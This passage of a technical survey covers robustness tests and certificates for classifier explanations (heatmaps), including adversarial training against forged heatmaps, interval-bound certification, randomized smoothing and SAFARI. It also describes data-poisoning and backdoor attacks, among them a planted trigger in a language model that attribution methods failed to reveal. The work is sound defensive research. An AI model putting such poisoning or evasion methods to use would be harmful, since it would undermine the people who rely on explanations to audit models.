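Meeting the equality definition for pairs with the same label does not imply local similarity. Suppose a recording has two readings, and the classifier labels it "normal" if the first is below zero and "abnormal" otherwise. The explainer returns the heatmap (1, 0) for every normal recording and (0, 1) for every abnormal one, so the system meets the equality definition. But the recordings (−0.001, 0) and (0.001, 0) are only 0.002 apart, while their heatmaps are 1.41 apart, so the system fails local similarity for any T below 1.41. It also fails every Lipschitz definition that covers pairs with different labels, because two such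 recordings can be arbitrarily close while their heatmaps stay 1.41 apart.

Similarity does not imply a Lipschitz limit either. In the TreeSHAP example of the previous section, a tiny step across a threshold moved the attribution from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) without changing the output. Similarity allows this jump if T is at least 0.71, but no value of K does. Lipschitz tests are therefore a poor choice for tree models, where correct attributions can jump.

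### What this means for testing

An attack searches for a pair of inputs that violates a definition of robustness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system meets the definition. A pair that violates a weaker definition also violates every stronger one. For example, two neighbours with the same label and very different heatmaps violate local similarity both with and without the label restriction.

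The most efficient heatmap test is an attack that ignores the label and looks for the largest heatmap change within the budget. In principle it covers both prediction-preserving attacks and untargeted dual attacks, because it may choose any input that they could choose, but in practice its search can miss inputs that a more specialised attack would find. The result also applies only to budgets no larger and tolerances no smaller than those tested, and to the same distance measure. Noppel notes that measures such as top-k overlap may not satisfy the rules for a distance, in which case the chain argument above would not apply to them.

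Evaluators also need a separate test for wrong labels, using an attack like PGD, and another for heatmaps that stay the same when the label changes, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. To address the second failure, Noppel considers also requiring d_E(h(x), h(x̃)) to exceed some minimum S whenever F(x) ≠ F(x̃).

This requirement conflicts with local similarity if S is at least T. Two recordings just on either side of the boundary between "normal" and "abnormal" would need heatmaps that differ by at most T and by more than S. A classifier that uses both labels on a continuous range of inputs always has such a boundary, so it can't meet both requirements everywhere. It can meet both around an input far enough from the boundary, because the label doesn't change there.

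The extra requirement is compatible with local similarity for pairs with the same label, so an evaluator can reasonably test for both. However, the two tests together still don't measure faithfulness. The explainer with one heatmap per class passes both perfectly, but gives a doctor no information beyond the label.

All of these tests also assume that the model itself is sound. Tests that make small changes to clean inputs miss backdoor attacks on training data and models, which Noppel also built.

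### Training on attacks against both outputs

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give attacked images their correct labels. Noppel, Hahnemann and colleagues extended this to heatmaps. Their training changes the classifier, whereas the retraining in the ADV² paper changed only the explainer. Their explainer, Grad-CAM, has no weights to train. It works like CAM, but weights each feature map from the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score.

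The training problem has two levels:

minimise over θ the average of L_outer(θ, x + δ*, y), where δ* maximises L_inner(θ, x + δ, y) within the budget

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the developer then adjusts the weights to do better on the result. In the simplest version, X-PGD-AT, the developer's loss is

L_outer = −log p_y(x̃) + λ × d_E(h(x̃), h₀(x))

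The first part is small when the classifier gives the attacked image its correct label. The second is small when the attacked image's heatmap resembles h₀(x), the original model's heatmap for the clean image.

An older method, RAR, used the retrained model's own clean heatmap instead of h₀, so a model could make that term zero by giving every image the same heatmap. Using h₀ avoids this but preserves the original model's mistakes. Hahnemann and colleagues decided against human annotations because these are rarely available and could force the model to rely on human concepts.

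Two further versions, X-TRADES and X-MART, add similar heatmap terms to two other adversarial training methods, TRADES and MART. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack, and MART gives more weight to images where the model has little confidence in the correct label.

#### The experiment

Noppel and colleagues trained three ResNet20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57%. The attack budget was 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and the goal of the targeted attacks was to make the heatmap show a square. Noppel and colleagues compared the three new methods with ordinary adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) and with three earlier methods for stabilising explanations (RAR, ATEX and CRC). ATEX and CRC also train on altered images, but don't search for the worst ones.

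A weak attack can make an undefended model look quite robust. The obvious objective for an explanation-preserving attack is to maximise the error on the correct label while keeping the heatmap fixed. Against undefended models, this left an accuracy of 62.8%, but targeting the most likely wrong class instead reduced accuracy to 0%. The error on the correct label can grow without limit and outweigh the heatmap term, whereas the error on a target class shrinks towards zero once the attack succeeds.

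Heatmap attacks also needed a longer search. Accuracy levelled off early, but the match to the target heatmap took at least 200 steps to settle, so the final tests used 500. A shorter search could therefore measure the robustness of the label reliably but greatly overstate that of the explanation.

#### Scores for one model and for two

Noppel measures four heatmap distances. In the table, h₀ is again the original model's heatmap, h is the retrained model's, and r is the attacker's target.

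| Score | Average distance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeability | d_E(h(x̃), r) | How far the attacked heatmap is from the target |
| Vulnerability | d_E(h(x̃), h(x)) | How far the attack moves the retrained model's heatmap |
| Fidelity | d_E(h₀(x), h(x)) | How far retraining has moved the clean heatmap |
| Deviation | d_E(h₀(x), h(x̃)) | The combined effect of retraining and attack |

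Despite its name, the fidelity score only compares two models' heatmaps and does not measure faithfulness. A lower score means the heatmaps are closer.

The first two scores use only the retrained model, and the last two compare it with the original. A model that gives every input the same heatmap would get a perfect vulnerability score of 0 but poor fidelity and deviation scores. Noppel points out that earlier studies of training against heatmap attacks did not compare the retrained model with the original.

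The main distance measure is the mean squared error per pixel. Noppel also reports the Pearson correlation and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity designed for natural images. These measures can rank heatmaps differently. Of two examples, one was twice as far from the square by squared error (0.04 against 0.02) but slightly closer by SSIM (0.81 against 0.78).

Seven people judged whether sample heatmaps were close to the target, and the distance threshold that best matched their majority votes was 0.084 for the square. The fooling rate, which measures the attack's success, is the share of attacked heatmaps whose distance to the target is below this threshold. Basing the threshold on human judgments is better than borrowing an overlap of 0.5 from object detection, although the people judged only whether heatmaps resembled the target, not whether they would deceive anyone.

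#### Results

The attacks in the table aimed for the square. For the three new methods and RAR, each of the two attacks was tested on a separate model trained on that attack. The clean accuracy is for the models in the dual columns.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, dual attack | Fooling rate, dual attack | Fooling rate, prediction-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
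| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| X-PGD-AT | 77.8% | 26.0% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| X-TRADES | 81.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| X-MART | 80.4% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 69.2% |
| RAR | 82.1% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% | 38.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't use heatmaps, did as well as or better than the new methods. Almost no attack produced the square, and the labels were also slightly more robust under the dual attack. The new methods' only clear advantage was higher accuracy on clean images.

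Noppel scored the label and the heatmap on the same attacked images, whereas earlier studies of this kind of training had used different images for each. Because the fooling rate is a success rate and not an average distance, the joint success rate is easy to pin down. Under the dual attack, ATEX models gave 96.3% of images a wrong label and 22.2% a forged heatmap, so between 18.5% and 22.2% had both. For undefended models the joint rate was 99.8%, and for PGD-AT it was at most 0.1%. (Some of the wrong labels were already wrong before the attack.)

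X-PGD-AT failed against prediction-preserving attacks even though it had trained on them: the attacker still produced the square on 99.9% of the images. The vulnerability score fell from 0.163 without a defence to 0.065, but this drop is misleading because the score is measured against the retrained model's clean heatmaps, which had moved by 0.099 from the originals. The deviation score, which is measured against the original heatmaps, improved only from 0.163 to 0.146.

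Untargeted attacks gave similar results. A prediction-preserving attack moved the heatmaps by 0.329 without a defence, by 0.303 with X-PGD-AT, and by only about 0.02 with each of the three ordinary methods.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATEX and CRC. Both are meant to defend against attacks on the explanation alone, and the settings for ATEX came from a different network architecture. The results for the three CRC models also had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points in the last column. The experiment covers only one explainer and one dataset of small images, so it can't show that ordinary adversarial training would protect Integrated Gradients or a time series explainer equally well.

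#### Cost

Each pass through the training data also took about six times as long with the new methods as with ordinary adversarial training, at about 600 seconds compared with 91 to 96. Most of the extra time went into finding the attacked images. A pass also took about 600 seconds with RAR, 120 seconds with CRC and 757 seconds with ATEX. ATEX needed 200 passes, or about 42 hours at this speed, compared with 15 minutes for the ten passes of PGD-AT. Repeating all the experiments would take about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors.

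### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

A developer rarely knows which heatmap an attacker will aim for. To test whether this matters, Noppel trained models against a target heatmap that highlighted one half of the image, then attacked them with a target that highlighted the other half. The fooling rate was at most 1% for every method, whichever half the training had used. Opposite halves are a demanding test, but they are simple shapes, and an attacker might prefer a heatmap that looks natural.

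Protection carried over less reliably between goals. These are the results when X-PGD-AT models faced a dual attack that aimed for the square:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 28% | 0% |
| Explanation-preserving | 37% | 0% |
| Prediction-preserving, square | 0% | 100% |
| Prediction-preserving, untargeted | 0% | 97% |
| Dual, square | 26% | 1% |
| Dual, untargeted | 28% | 1% |

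Training on attacks that change the label protected both outputs. Training on explanation-preserving attacks protected them even better than training on the dual attack, although the models were tested against the dual attack. Training on prediction-preserving attacks protected neither output. The labels stayed vulnerable because those attacks try to keep the label correct, so the model never learns to resist a change of label. Noppel attributes the vulnerability of X-PGD-AT's heatmaps to a search that found no satisfactory training settings, but doesn't explain it further.

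### Can training make an explanation too stable?

X-PGD-AT trains models to keep the heatmap close to the original on every attacked image. A user would want this when the label also stays correct. But under the dual attack, the models still mislabeled roughly 60% to 75% of the images, and the training objective makes no exception for them. In those cases, a stable heatmap may hide a real change in how the classifier reached its decision.

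If an attack changes how much the score depends on part of the input but leaves the heatmap unchanged, the heatmap must be wrong for at least one of the clean and attacked inputs. Infidelity measures this error by comparing the change in score that an attribution predicts when part of the input is altered with the change that actually occurs. Suppose hiding the spike lowers the score for "normal" by 0.8 on a clean heartbeat, but by only 0.2 on the attacked one. An unchanged attribution predicts the same drop p for both. The two errors, |p − 0.8| and |p − 0.2|, add up to at least 0.6, so at least one prediction is off by 0.3 or more.

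*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the reverse argument. It proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst-case infidelity near the input must be high. So the explanation should change about as much as the model's behaviour does. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea using ratios like those described earlier, which compare the change in an explanation with the change in the input or the model. Researchers normally use these ratios to find explanations that change too much, but a very low ratio after a large change inside the model could equally be a warning that the explanation changes too little.

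Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable and often lowers its infidelity as well. In their view, the real tension is between describing the model at one exact point and describing its average behaviour nearby. For example, with the ripple function from the section on image classifiers, averaging removes the ripple from the heatmap and leaves the slope that produced nearly all of the output. An averaged attribution still follows the model if its behaviour changes across the whole neighbourhood, but penalising any movement of the heatmap doesn't guarantee this.

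The heatmaps of one of Noppel's models, X-TRADES, look too stable. The model was trained on prediction-preserving attacks that aimed for the square, and its clean accuracy was 88%. A dual attack that tried to move the heatmaps as far as possible cut accuracy to 3% but moved the heatmaps by only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.34 for undefended models. A person who relied on the heatmaps to notice an attack would have seen little sign of this one. As in the time series tests, the heatmaps could still be faithful, and none of Noppel's scores for this experiment can show whether they are.

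He also chose the training settings in a way that favours stable heatmaps. For explanation-preserving attacks, half of the selection score measured how close the heatmaps stayed to the clean ones under attack. The attacker's settings were also chosen partly to keep the heatmaps close, so the defender and the attacker shared that goal.

Noppel himself raises the problem when discussing explanation-guided learning, which trains models to produce heatmaps that match human annotations. This is meant to stop a model from using shortcuts, such as recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. The training objective combines a label term with a heatmap term, much like the objective an attacker would use to forge explanations by manipulating the model. He therefore questions whether the trained models ignore the watermark or only stop highlighting it in their heatmaps.

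*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) supports this doubt. In controlled experiments with planted shortcuts, models with more plausible heatmaps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible heatmaps. In one setting where the shortcut was a patch in the image, most gradient heatmaps appeared to move off the patch and onto the object, but scores for how well they identified the features that mattered were mixed. The experiments didn't involve an attacker, but they show that training can improve how a heatmap looks without a matching improvement in what the model does.

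Ordinary adversarial training gives less cause for suspicion, because its objective contains no heatmap term that a model could satisfy superficially. Its heatmaps are stable as a by-product of making the classifier harder to fool. They can still be unfaithful, however, and Noppel says the reasons for the method's success remain unclear. He suggests checking explanations with quality measures, such as how far the score falls when the highlighted pixels are hidden. These measures usually average over many inputs to reduce noise, so whether they could identify an individual forged heatmap is an open question.

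## Guaranteed bounds and failure probabilities in place of attack success

Noppel's attacks forged almost no heatmaps on adversarially trained models, but a stronger search might have succeeded, as Square Attack did on tree models where ZOO had failed. Certificates and failure probabilities don't depend on the strength of an attack. A certificate is a proof that no altered input within the budget can change an output by more than a stated amount. A failure probability is the chance that a random change within the budget causes a failure.

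### A network small enough to check by hand

A simple example uses a heartbeat reduced to two readings, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and a network with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

a = x₁ − x₂

b = x₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.1

score = 2 × ReLU(a) + 2 × ReLU(b)

The label is "normal" if the score is above 0.5. Here a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so both units are on and the score is 1.2. The gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the score entirely to the first reading.

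The attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. Moving the input to (1.1, 0.4) is a successful prediction-preserving attack. At that point b is −0.05, so the second unit switches off. The score is 1.4 and the label is still "normal", but the gradient is now (2, −2), so the two readings matter equally.

The second unit is off for only 6.25% of the inputs within the budget, so an evaluator who tried ten at random would miss the problem 52% of the time. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, scores stability with ten random perturbations per image and rightly calls the result an approximation rather than a worst-case bound.

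### Carrying intervals through the network

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute a range for the gradient that holds for every input within the budget. They replace each number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain it, first going forward to the score and then backward to the gradient:

| Quantity | Clean value | Interval |
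|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| b | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Score | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| Slope of ReLU(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of ReLU(b) | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gradient for x₁ | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Gradient for x₂ | 0 | −2 to 0 |

The lowest possible value of a is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which occurs when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ is at its highest. Since b can be positive or negative, the slope of its unit can be anything from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is 2 minus this slope, so it lies between 1 and 2.

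The whole interval for the score is above 0.5, which proves that the label can't change. With several classes, the lowest possible score of the winning class must be above the highest possible score of every other class. *TorchLean* (2026) builds this argument into the proof checker Lean, so a computer can verify the certificate.

To rule out a targeted attack on the heatmap, Wicker and colleagues find the point within the gradient intervals that is closest to the attacker's target. If the target is (0, 1), the closest point is (1, 0), and the mean squared error between them is 1. No attack can then succeed if success requires an error of 0.5 or less. For an untargeted attack, they use the point in the intervals that is farthest from the clean gradient. In this example, that point is (2, −2).

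These intervals contain every reachable gradient, but they can also include unreachable ones. The example network has only two gradients within the budget, (1, 0) and (2, −2), yet the intervals also allow (1, −2) and (2, 0). The true range of the score is 1.1 to 1.4, much narrower than the computed range of 0.6 to 1.9. If the label depended on whether the score was above 1, it would still never change within the budget, but the intervals couldn't prove it.

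In Noppel's hierarchy, this guarantee counts as local similarity around one fixed input, with no condition on the label. It covers the plain gradient but not LIME or a learned mask. Wicker and colleagues also certify gradients against small changes to the network's weights.

#### Results and cost

Intervals tend to widen with every layer, so normally trained networks rarely get a useful certificate. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. They tested this on six datasets:

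| Dataset | Input | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | Personal records | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 2% for every 0.01 of training budget |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Small chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Small photographs of skin | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Small images of blood cells | 20% |

On the personal records, the attacker tried to make gender one of the five most important features. On the images, the targets were small squares in the corners. The share of BloodMNIST images certified against these targets rose from 0% to 73%.

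On MNIST, a heatmap counts as forged if its mean squared error from a target square is at most 0.04. But a blank heatmap would meet this threshold, since its error from a 25-pixel square is only 25/784 = 0.032. Wicker and colleagues presumably scaled the heatmaps or the distance in a way the paper doesn't describe.

For the simpler of two MNIST networks, the certificate proved that no possible image could make the gradient highlight a corner. This guarantee is strong, but it also covers an image whose only ink is in a corner, where a useful heatmap might well need to highlight that corner. The training pushes the network towards being linear around each input, and a fully linear network has the same gradient everywhere.

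On PneumoniaMNIST, attacks on the normally trained network mostly failed, but the intervals couldn't certify its explanations, so the network may be robust or the attacks may have been weak. Training to certify the label narrowed the gradient intervals, but they were still about a hundred times wider than after training to certify the gradient. So Hahnemann and colleagues could be right that ordinary adversarial training protects heatmaps, even if this method can't prove it.

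Computing the intervals takes about as long as four ordinary passes through the network. The method is limited mainly by the kind of network it can handle. It doesn't support pooling or batch normalisation, two very common layers, and the intervals become too wide to be useful on a large network such as VGG-16, which Dombrowski and colleagues attacked. The largest networks tested had a little over half a million weights. Exact methods exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, also describes interval bounds as conservative and limited to certain architectures.

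### Guarantees for averaged heatmaps

Randomized smoothing works on large networks because it needs only their outputs. The evaluator adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common result. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) used this idea to limit how many of a heatmap's top pixels an attacker could displace. Its guarantee is probabilistic, but it came three years before Wicker and colleagues described their method as the first formal certification of explanations for general neural networks.

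*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. For each of 100 noisy copies of an image, the method marks the top K% of pixels in the heatmap as important and the rest as unimportant. In the heartbeat example, it would certify reading 90 if that reading were marked important in 97 copies, but abstain on reading 110 if that one were marked important in 60.

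They tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For heatmaps computed at the input layer, LRP (which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer) and RISE (which hides random parts of the image) had the most certified pixels. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had almost none.

A certificate can be valid even when the explanation is useless. At the final layer, the plain gradient was among the most certifiable explainers, but on one classifier its heatmaps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four photographs side by side, the heatmaps highlighted the one that matched the class no more reliably than chance.

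The certified budget is also very small, limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.10. An ADV² attack may change each of an image's 150,528 colour values by up to 0.031, for a total length of about 12. That is 120 times the certified limit if both studies use the same brightness scale. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels, not to the original heatmap, and Anani and colleagues assume, but do not certify, that the label stays the same.

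Noise can also provide a guarantee about typical behaviour. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) computes a confidence interval for the median score of each feature under random noise. With ten noisy copies, for example, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the median with 97.9% probability, whatever the distribution. Gan and colleagues report that their method helps against both prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks, but the interval does not bound the worst case.

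### SAFARI: the worst case and the probability of failure

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures how bad a failure can be and how often one occurs, for both prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving failures. These are joint measures because the label condition and the heatmap condition must hold for the same altered input, whereas the ADV² and time series studies report separate averages.

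A heatmap counts as changed if its correlation with the clean heatmap is below 0.4, as preserved if the correlation is above 0.6, and as neither if it falls in between.

A genetic search, which needs only the system's outputs, estimates the worst case. With 500,000 inputs for each method, the largest heatmap change it found, measured by mean squared error, was about 6 times the largest found by random sampling on MNIST, 72 times on CIFAR-10 and 250 times on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The true maximum could be larger, because the search doesn't prove that no larger change exists.

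The failure probability is the share of all inputs within the budget that would cause a failure. This share is often too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Subset simulation, a method from reliability engineering, splits the rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one input in 100,000 has a correlation below 0.4. The evaluator first finds a looser threshold that a tenth of random inputs meet, then generates more inputs that meet it and finds a stricter threshold that a tenth of those meet. After five such steps, the threshold reaches 0.4 and the estimate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

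This method took 27,500 samples to estimate the probability of one of the failures on MNIST, which was about 2 in 100 billion. Ordinary sampling would have needed over a trillion samples for the same precision.

The next table gives averages over 100 images. The curvature penalty is a training term that penalizes rapid changes in the gradient. Subset simulation stopped at about 10⁻⁴³, so values near this are not real estimates.

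| Dataset and training | Lowest correlation, label kept | Probability that heatmap changes, label kept | Highest correlation, label changed | Probability that heatmap is preserved, label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.06 | 10⁻² | 0.93 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.21 | 10⁻¹² | 0.59 | 10⁻³⁹ |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.02 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.85 | 10⁻³¹ |
| CIFAR-10, curvature penalty | 0.08 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.81 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
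| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.25 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.80 | 10⁻⁴² |
| CelebA, ordinary | 0.08 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.86 | 10⁻³¹ |
| CelebA, curvature penalty | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.86 | 10⁻⁴² |
| CelebA, adversarial | 0.55 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.81 | 10⁻⁴² |

The CelebA rows show why neither measure can replace the other. With the curvature penalty, the probability that a random change disturbs the heatmap falls by more than 30 orders of magnitude. But the penalty makes the system hardly any safer against an attacker, because the search still finds inputs whose heatmaps have almost nothing in common with the original.

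Adversarial training improved the first worst case more than the penalty did on all three datasets, which agrees with Noppel's results. The second worst case is harder to interpret for these models. The search for a wrong label narrowly failed on average, so it is unclear which images the correlations cover.

The probabilities also need some caution. Huang and colleagues checked subset simulation against 100 million ordinary samples for one image, at probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million, where ordinary sampling finds only about two failures. Nobody has checked the much smaller values in the table. The averages also use logarithms, which can hide bad cases. If 99 images had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴³ and one failed every time, the average would still be about 10⁻⁴³.

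No explainer did best on both kinds of failure. On MNIST, explanations from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were the hardest to change while the label stayed the same. When the label changed, all the explainers performed similarly, with LRP slightly ahead. Testing LIME and SHAP this way is very slow. A thousand LIME heatmaps for CelebA took 740 seconds, so the full genetic search would take about four days per image.

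### What each result allows an evaluator to claim

| Result | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | At least one input within the budget causes a failure | How common such inputs are |
| An attack fails | This search found no failure | Whether a better search would |
| A bound is tight enough | No input within the budget causes a failure | What happens with a larger budget |
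| A bound is too loose | Nothing about the system | Whether a failure exists |
| A probability is low | Random changes of one kind rarely cause a failure | What a deliberate search would find |

The low probability is the right evidence for a hospital worried about electrical noise in its recordings, as long as that noise resembles the random changes in the test. SAFARI treats every change within the budget as equally likely, but some changes may be more likely than others in real sensor noise.

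Certifying only the heatmap of a coupled system leads to the defender's dilemma, because any attack that flips the label then also preserves the explanation. Certifying only the label rules out explanation-preserving and dual attacks, since both need a wrong label, but a prediction-preserving attack can still change the heatmap. Ruling out all three types of attack requires certifying both the label and the heatmap for the same input and budget.

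The intervals in the small network above provide both kinds of bound in one calculation. Wicker and colleagues computed both for MNIST but reported them separately, so their results again give only a range for the share of images with both certificates.

### Recent guarantees that involve both outputs

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose a single certificate for both predictions and explanations. They start from a theorem about two models, one that ignores a feature and one that gives it a large weight. If the feature is zero in all the test data, both models make the same predictions, so no score based on those predictions can distinguish them. Their gradients differ, because the gradient includes the weight even when the feature is zero. In their demonstration, activating the feature lowered the second model's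 accuracy from 0.82 to 0.41.

The certificate requires predictions to be reliable and explanations to be both faithful and stable. Its guarantee is statistical and holds only if new data resemble the data used to issue it, or differ in limited ways, so it doesn't cover every input within a perturbation budget. In most of the experiments, stability refers to the model's overall pattern of attributions, not the heatmap of one altered input.

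Shakhovska and colleagues test an adversary that poisons the training data. On a classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely, a planted cue raised the attack's success from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on the validation data went up. Attribution drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and they present this rise as the signal for detecting the attack. But elsewhere in the paper they set the limit for a stable explanation at 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed that test.

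In a similar test on a language model, explanations from Integrated Gradients revealed nothing. They were computed on clean text, and the method can't score a trigger phrase that isn't in the text.

Another approach makes the explanation a proven statement about the label. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the label however the other features change within the budget. If readings 80 to 100 form such a set for a normal heartbeat, no attacker within the budget can flip the label by changing only the readings outside the spike. This rules out cases like beat B in the time series section, where changes elsewhere flipped the label while the heatmap stayed on the spike. The budget has to be large enough for an attacker to flip the label by changing all the features, since otherwise an empty set would be enough. *Towards Verified and Targeted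 Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also derives its explanations from a verified robustness property. Neither kind of proof guarantees that an altered heartbeat would get the same explanation.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, estimate a related property by sampling. They show the classifier only the features that an explanation selects, then reveal a few more at random and check whether the label changes. In one example, revealing three extra patches of a photograph changed the label from sea turtle to coral reef. If 299 random additions in a row leave the label unchanged, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such additions would change it. Jin and colleagues say this certifies "hard" stability, but their definition of that term allows no exceptions, and sampling can't establish that without trying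 every case.

For time series, the available certificates cover only the classifier or detector. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) uses randomized smoothing to certify labels, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies an anomaly detector against changes measured by dynamic time warping. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) searches for general conditions under which a time series is guaranteed to get a particular label, but finds none for most of its classes.

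No published certificate seems to cover both the label and the attribution of a time series for every input within a budget. Recording length isn't the obstacle, since an ECG window of 360 readings is smaller than an MNIST image. The interval method could already handle a small convolutional classifier without pooling, explained by its plain gradient. Explainers such as TimeX++ would need a different calculation because their heatmaps come from a second network, whose output an evaluator would also have to bound.
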